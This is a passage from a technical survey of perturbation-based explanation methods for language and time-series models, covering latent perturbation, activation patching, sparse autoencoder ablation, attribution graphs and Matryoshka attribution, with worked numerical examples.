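Realistic alternatives can still be useful for evaluation. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods in Autoregressive Language Models*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) argue that deletion tests are unreliable for models trained to predict the next token, because prompts with deletions are unlike the models' training data. They instead generate counterfactuals, fluent texts altered to change the model's answer, and use them to test explanations. This removes the error caused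 by unfamiliar prompts, but the generator can introduce another if it replaces some words more easily than others. Using one generator for the explanations and a different one for the test would reduce that risk.

The evidence that realistic samples help is mixed. The clearest reason for doubt is that XPROB, whose texts are often ungrammatical, matched XPROAX in the confidence test and was more stable. XSPELLS and ABELE used the same decoder as XPROAX but did much worse. Among these methods, grammar seems to matter less than whether the samples stay close to the input, vary and include both labels. This conclusion applies to classifiers of short reviews, where a few emotive words often decide the label, and may not hold for translators.

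### Explaining one opaque model with another

Cai and colleagues also object that an autoencoder is itself a neural network that nobody can fully explain, and that it may be more complicated than the classifier. Using it to explain the classifier could leave two unexplained models instead of one. Their earlier experiments give this objection some support, because changing the autoencoder greatly changed the quality of the explanations. In the 2023 paper, they call for a certification process for generators used in explanation methods, partly because a generator may have learned social biases from its training data.

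The best reply is that the autoencoder only generates texts, which anyone can read, and the classifier itself labels them. If the classifier gives "the rooms were very good" a low score, that is a fact about the classifier, whether the autoencoder or a person wrote the sentence.

This reply works for individual examples but less well for a surrogate's weights, which depend on the whole collection of texts. If the autoencoder never replaces a certain word, or always changes two words together, the weights will be misleading even if every label is correct. Readers can detect some of these problems by counting how often each word changes or by repeating the analysis with another generator. XPROB makes their cause easier to trace because each edit follows from word counts, but its collection of texts can also be biased.

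The objection applies more strongly to XSPELLS because its decision tree splits on latent dimensions. A rule such as "dimension 47 is above 0.3" has no obvious meaning, so the reader has to guess the reasons from the example sentences. XPROAX avoids this by fitting its surrogate to words and using the latent space only to find texts.

### Time series

Latent perturbation is also attractive for time series, such as heart recordings or industrial sensor output, because they have no natural equivalent of deleting a word. A flat line in a heart recording is itself an alarming signal, so setting part of the recording to zero does not remove information neutrally. Altering points independently would produce jagged curves that no heart generates. An autoencoder trained on real recordings can instead change the height or timing of a beat while keeping the rest of the curve plausible.

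LASTS, introduced in *Explaining Any Time Series Classifier* (2020), applies the approach of XSPELLS and ABELE to time series. It generates a neighbourhood in the latent space, fits a decision tree to the codes, and decodes examples and counterexamples that follow the tree's rules. It then fits a second tree to the decoded series using shapelets, which are short characteristic segments of a curve. This tree's rules describe which segments a series must or must not contain to receive a label. For example, a recording might be labelled abnormal if it contains a particular double peak. These rules make LASTS easier to understand than XSPELLS because they refer to visible shapes instead of latent dimensions.

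TimeSAE (2026) explains black-box time-series models using a sparse autoencoder, which is trained so that only a few latent features are active for any input. In principle, this makes perturbations easier to interpret than adding noise to every dimension of a dense code. If one active feature corresponded to a daily peak in electricity use, an explainer could switch it off, decode the altered series, and see whether the model's forecast changed. Sparsity alone doesn't guarantee that a feature has such a clear meaning, or that switching it off leaves the rest of the series intact. Researchers need to check both on the decoded curves before treating a change in the forecast as evidence about the daily peak.

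## Perturbing a language model's own intermediate representations

An explainer with white-box access can change a language model's intermediate representations instead of altering input sentences. The model turns each token into a vector and updates it layer by layer. These intermediate representations are usually called activations. A program can record one, change it, and let the model finish the calculation from there. This change acts directly on the model being explained, whereas SOCRAT perturbs the code of a separate autoencoder.

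### Activation patching

The simplest such change replaces an activation with one from another input. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, illustrate it with the prompts "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of":

1. Run the model on the Paris prompt and record its output, such as its score for "France".
2. Run it on the Rome prompt and store the activations.
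3. Run the Paris prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one token with the stored one.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from the first run.

Suppose "France" normally leads "Italy" by 5 points. If replacing the vector for "Paris" in an early layer gives "Italy" the lead, that vector carried the identity of the city. If the same replacement in a late layer changes nothing, the model had already copied the information elsewhere, probably to the last token, where it predicts the next word. Repeating the test at every layer and token maps where the information is, but this takes 160 patched runs for a five-token prompt in a 32-layer model.

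A single replacement that has no effect is weak evidence that the model ignores the information, since Li and colleagues patched a quarter of the layers at a time to get enough cases in which the output changed. When a replacement does change the output, it is hard to tell which information caused the change, because patching swaps everything in the vector at once. The vector for "Paris" contains everything the model has computed about that token, including its language and its position in the sentence.

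### Ablating one feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) divides an activation into smaller parts. It approximates the activation *x* as a sum of learned directions $d_j$, each multiplied by a size $z_j$ that is zero or positive. A basic version minimises

$$\Bigl\|x-\sum_j z_j d_j\Bigr\|^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, the sparsity term, pushes most of the sizes to zero. An SAE expands a vector into a longer list of mostly zeros, as TimeSAE does for time series, whereas SOCRAT's autoencoder compresses its input. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, corresponds to one concept, which they guess by reading the texts that activate the feature most.

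A researcher can test what a feature does by ablating it, which means subtracting $z_j d_j$ from the activation and running the rest of the model. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example from Gemma-2-9B in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues ranked the features by how strongly their activity was associated with the model's output over many prompts. Ablating the top feature hardly changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd, a much smaller edit, raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making "Turkish" less likely.

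They chose this example after seeing the results, but the overall results are consistent with it. Across four combinations of model and SAE, they checked how often each method predicted the direction of an ablation's effect, counting only ablations that had one. The gradient was right in 91–97% of cases and the association in 17–35%, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because the association used a feature's activity only at the last token, and so predicted no change for features active only at earlier ones. One backward pass gives gradient predictions for every feature, so a researcher can use them to choose which features to ablate.

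### How the sparsity penalty distorts an ablation

The sparsity term also makes the active features too small. Suppose an activation contains one feature with a true size of 2, and *λ* is 0.5. The autoencoder then minimises

$$(2-z)^2+0.5z.$$

The derivative, −2(2 − *z*) + 0.5, is zero at *z* = 1.75. The missing 0.25 is part of the reconstruction error, the difference between the activation and the SAE's approximation of it.

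If the researcher adds the reconstruction error back during the ablation, as Guo and colleagues did, 0.25 remains of the original 2, or 12.5%. If the output responds in proportion, the measured effect will be 12.5% too small. Dropping the error removes the whole feature, but also everything else the autoencoder missed. If the activation contained grammatical information that no feature represents, that information disappears too, and a change in the output could come from either loss.

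Another option is to drop the error from both the original and ablated runs and compare their outputs. The runs then differ only in the feature, but both use a degraded model. Keeping the error seems better for explaining the original model, because the ablation then changes only what the SAE attributed to the feature.

Shrinkage affects weak features most, because the penalty subtracts the same 0.25 from every active feature in this example. A feature with a true size of 0.5 has a fitted value of 0.25, so ablation removes only half of it. A feature with a true size of 0.25 or less has a fitted value of zero, so ablating it does nothing. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) measures shrinkage by the single factor that, multiplied by the reconstructions, would bring them closest to the originals. In the first example that factor is 2/1.75, or about 1.14. Multiplying by it would correct the feature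 of size 2 but could not restore a feature the penalty has set to zero.

TopK autoencoders avoid shrinkage by keeping a fixed number of features for each token and putting no penalty on their size. The fitted value in the example would then be 2. However, removing the penalty can make ablation results less reproducible.

### How much an autoencoder misses

One way to measure an SAE's error is to replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that this can degrade the model about as much as training it with only 10% of the computation.

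A common score, loss recovered, compares the damage from replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction to the damage from replacing it with zeros. Suppose the model's average prediction loss is 3.0 normally, 10.0 with zeros and 3.35 with the reconstruction. The SAE has recovered 95% of the loss, but the extra 0.35 means that the correct next token typically gets about 30% less probability.

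The share of variance explained can be even more misleading. Some models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, and these can put almost all of the variance along one direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. When that direction accounts for 99.9% of the total, missing a third of the rest lowers the share explained by only about 0.03 percentage points.

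Massive activations also affect which features look important. Delisle and Tan trained TopK autoencoders several times on the same data with different random starting values, and ranked the features by how much ablating each one increased the model's loss. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

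This happens because different sets of features can reconstruct the dominant direction equally well. Suppose the activation is (10, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) and size 10 reproduces it exactly. So do two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with size 6.25, because their vertical parts cancel. Ablating the first of these two leaves (5, −3.75), which has a vertical part that the original activation lacked. Delisle and Tan found that such leftovers caused 88–100% of the average damage from ablating a top-50 feature in four models. The ranking therefore measured a side effect of how the autoencoder divided the activation.

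A penalty on size favours the single feature, since 10 is less than 6.25 + 6.25. Adding a small penalty to the TopK objective for GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%. Sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%, so the penalty that causes shrinkage can be useful if it is weak enough.

Their main remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Inserting the new SAEs harmed the model up to 44% less. Reconstruction error outside the dominant direction fell by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% for the other models tested. The remedy therefore makes rankings more stable but leaves most of the reconstruction error. It is also less necessary for the two Gemma 2 models, in which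 87% and 92% of the top features already recurred.

### Attribution graphs

Ablating features one at a time does not show how they affect each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced a method that connects features in an attribution graph, which traces one output token back to the prompt. The features come from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE. A transcoder uses the input of an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, to predict the MLP's output. Its features therefore represent steps in the MLP's calculation, unlike an SAE's, which represent the result.

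The transcoder's training objective again has a reconstruction term and a sparsity term. The sparsity term uses tanh, which levels off as a feature grows, so it should shrink large features less than the linear penalty in the earlier example. Even so, the reconstruction error was 11.5% with 10 million features in an 18-layer research model, and 21.7% with 30 million features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the research model's MLPs with the features, the most likely next token changed for half of the test prompts.

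To explain a particular prompt, they add the missing error back as a constant at every layer and token. They also hold the attention patterns at their original values. The output is then identical to the original model's, and each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier in the graph. The graph has four types of node:

- input tokens;
- active features, each at a particular token;
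- error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder missed;
- possible output tokens.

The weight of an edge is the activation of the source feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an explanation that reaches an error node stops there.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues sum each node's influence on the output over all paths, using the same matrix series that CAGE applies to sentences, and remove the least influential nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20%.

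An attribution graph may trace only part of the influence back to the prompt, whereas CAGE must trace all of it. In the graph for "telephone" as the continuation of "Examiner interviews are available via", 61% of the influence came from the input tokens. The other 39% came from error nodes and remains unexplained.

Researchers then merge related features by hand into supernodes. In a prompt that asks for an acronym, for example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the initial "D" mattered to the answer, so the three could form one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues also tried clustering features automatically by their connections in the graph, which is similar to SOCRAT's graph partitioning, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

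### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It could have first identified the state as Texas and then found its capital, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

The attribution graph contained two routes to "Austin", a longer one through "Texas" and a shortcut that bypassed it. On the longer route, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activated a group that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both fed into a group labelled "say Austin".

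They checked the graph by perturbing supernodes in the original model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" produced answers that were not capitals.

For the final test, they made a second graph with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified its features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model's output was "Sacramento". This is effectively activation patching for a single concept. It is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain the answer "Sacramento".

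In these perturbations, Ameisen and colleagues set features to a negative multiple of their original value because ablating them, or setting them to zero, often changed the output too little. They suspect that this is because their interventions capture the model's mechanisms incompletely. In the earlier one-feature example, reversing the fitted value of 1.75 changes the total from 2 to −1.5. This kind of test shows that a feature can control the output, but it overstates how much the feature originally contributed.

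The check is also partly circular. With the attention patterns fixed, a direct effect of one feature on another is almost guaranteed to match the graph, because both follow from the same weights. Effects that pass through several features could fail to appear, so checking for them does test the graph. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

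### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues chose the Dallas example from their successes. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Broader tests suggest that the graphs are more reliable over short distances. On 20 prompts, the influence between pairs of features in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. Ameisen and colleagues also applied the same perturbations to the original model and its replacement. The resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Long chains of features in a graph therefore need more checking than single steps.

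Reconstruction error can hide the explanation entirely. When a prompt asked for malware in deliberately garbled spelling, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal. The transcoder had probably been trained on little text like this, which made the method least informative on unusual inputs that a safety researcher might most want to understand.

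Holding attention patterns fixed causes a different kind of failure. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features that marked the text after "(B)". It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that happened through attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through interactions between features.

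### Grouping features with a language model

Annotating one attribution graph by hand can take one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the task to GPT-5 mini. The model describes each feature using five texts that activate it and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features into supernodes, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and merges or removes supernodes.

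The results were compared with human annotations of 15 graphs for Gemma-2-2B. A description was also generated for each supernode, and a language model used the description to pick a member of that supernode from ten features. In a separate test, the model had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated a feature in the supernode.

| Grouping | Correct feature | Correct texts | Features per group |
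|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 7.1 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The automatic groups were at least as easy to recognise as the human ones. But groups score well on both tests when their members share a theme, whereas a supernode should contain features that have the same function in the calculation. GPT-5 mini had no access to the graph's edges, or to the layer and token of each feature. SOCRAT has the opposite limitation, since it groups tokens only by the strength of their connections and not by their meaning.

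A test on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, provides better evidence. The method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable feature that the method had missed. As expected, setting these supernodes to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it.

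The cost was about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features. That makes large searches affordable, but when Patel and colleagues searched 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and reviewed ten, they considered only two interesting. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known steps. Automatic grouping seems good enough to suggest where to look, as long as someone then tests the groups by perturbing them.

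### Matryoshka attribution

Like deleting one sentence at a time, patching one component at a time can miss information that is stored twice, and testing all 2ⁿ subsets of *n* components is impossible. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead train a score for each component, which can be a neuron, an attention head or an SAE feature. Training uses pairs of prompts with different answers and repeats four steps:

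1. Pick a random number *k* of components to keep.
2. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to *k*.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, mixing each component's value with its value from the other prompt. A weight of 1 keeps the component unchanged, and a weight of 0 patches it completely.
4. Adjust the scores so that the model favours the original answer more strongly.

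The weight of component *i* is

$$\alpha_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i+c_k)}},$$

where $s_i$ is its score and the constant $c_k$ makes the weights add up to *k*. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, the weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for *k* = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for *k* = 2. Every weight rises with *k*, so the components kept at a small *k* remain in the larger sets, like nested Matryoshka dolls. One round of training therefore ranks all the components.

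On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 combinations of task and model, the method averaged 5.6 on the official leaderboard, and the runner-up averaged 1.95. The score measures how strongly the model favours the original answer, averaged over different numbers of kept components. Reduced models that favoured the answer as strongly as the complete model would score about 1, so 5.6 means they favoured it several times more strongly. This is useful for finding components that promote an answer, but the reduced models do not closely match the complete model's behaviour. The method also has an advantage on this benchmark because its training maximises the same preference.

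Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit and mostly reflects large sets of components. They also measured how often the model still preferred the original answer, giving more weight to small sets. By this measure, their method was either the best or close behind integrated gradients, depending on the type of component. This more modest result is probably a better guide to how well the method finds small explanations.

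When the components are SAE features, the reconstruction error has its own score. A high score would indicate that the answer depends on something the features do not represent. However, the scores apply to a whole set of prompts, so they can't explain a single answer the way an attribution graph or SOCRAT can.

### Comparison with black-box explanations

Building an attribution graph requires the model's weights and a transcoder trained for that model, whereas SOCRAT needs only input and output text. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder takes about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for a model with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* builds graphs for models that already have transcoders. Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic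 and Google DeepMind.

SOCRAT groups input and output words, while a supernode groups features that a person or a language model has to interpret. Merging all the features at each token gives a format closer to SOCRAT's. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, did this for a Llama model that answered questions from retrieved documents, comparing 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers on each of three datasets. Graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections between tokens, and their influence was less concentrated at one point. These are associations, and easier questions might produce both better answers and different graphs.

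A black-box explanation can't show intermediate steps. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" would change "Austin" to "Sacramento" whether the model had worked out the state or memorised both pairs, so SOCRAT would produce the same explanation either way. For the dancer sentence, an attribution graph might show a feature for feminine nouns between "charming" and "danseuse", if the transcoder had learned such a feature and the effect did not depend on a change in attention. Each French word would need its own graph.

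Editing activations has its own version of the "movie bad" problem, because an edited vector may be one that no sentence would produce. The model's response to such a vector may be poor evidence of how it handles ordinary text. Guo and colleagues found that when they pushed an activation along a feature's direction, nearly all the typical edit lay outside the range of variation among similar prompts. Each comparison included at most eleven prompts, so a larger sample would cover more of that range. When an effect found inside the model concerns a particular word, changing that word in the prompt is a simple way to check whether the effect also occurs with real text.
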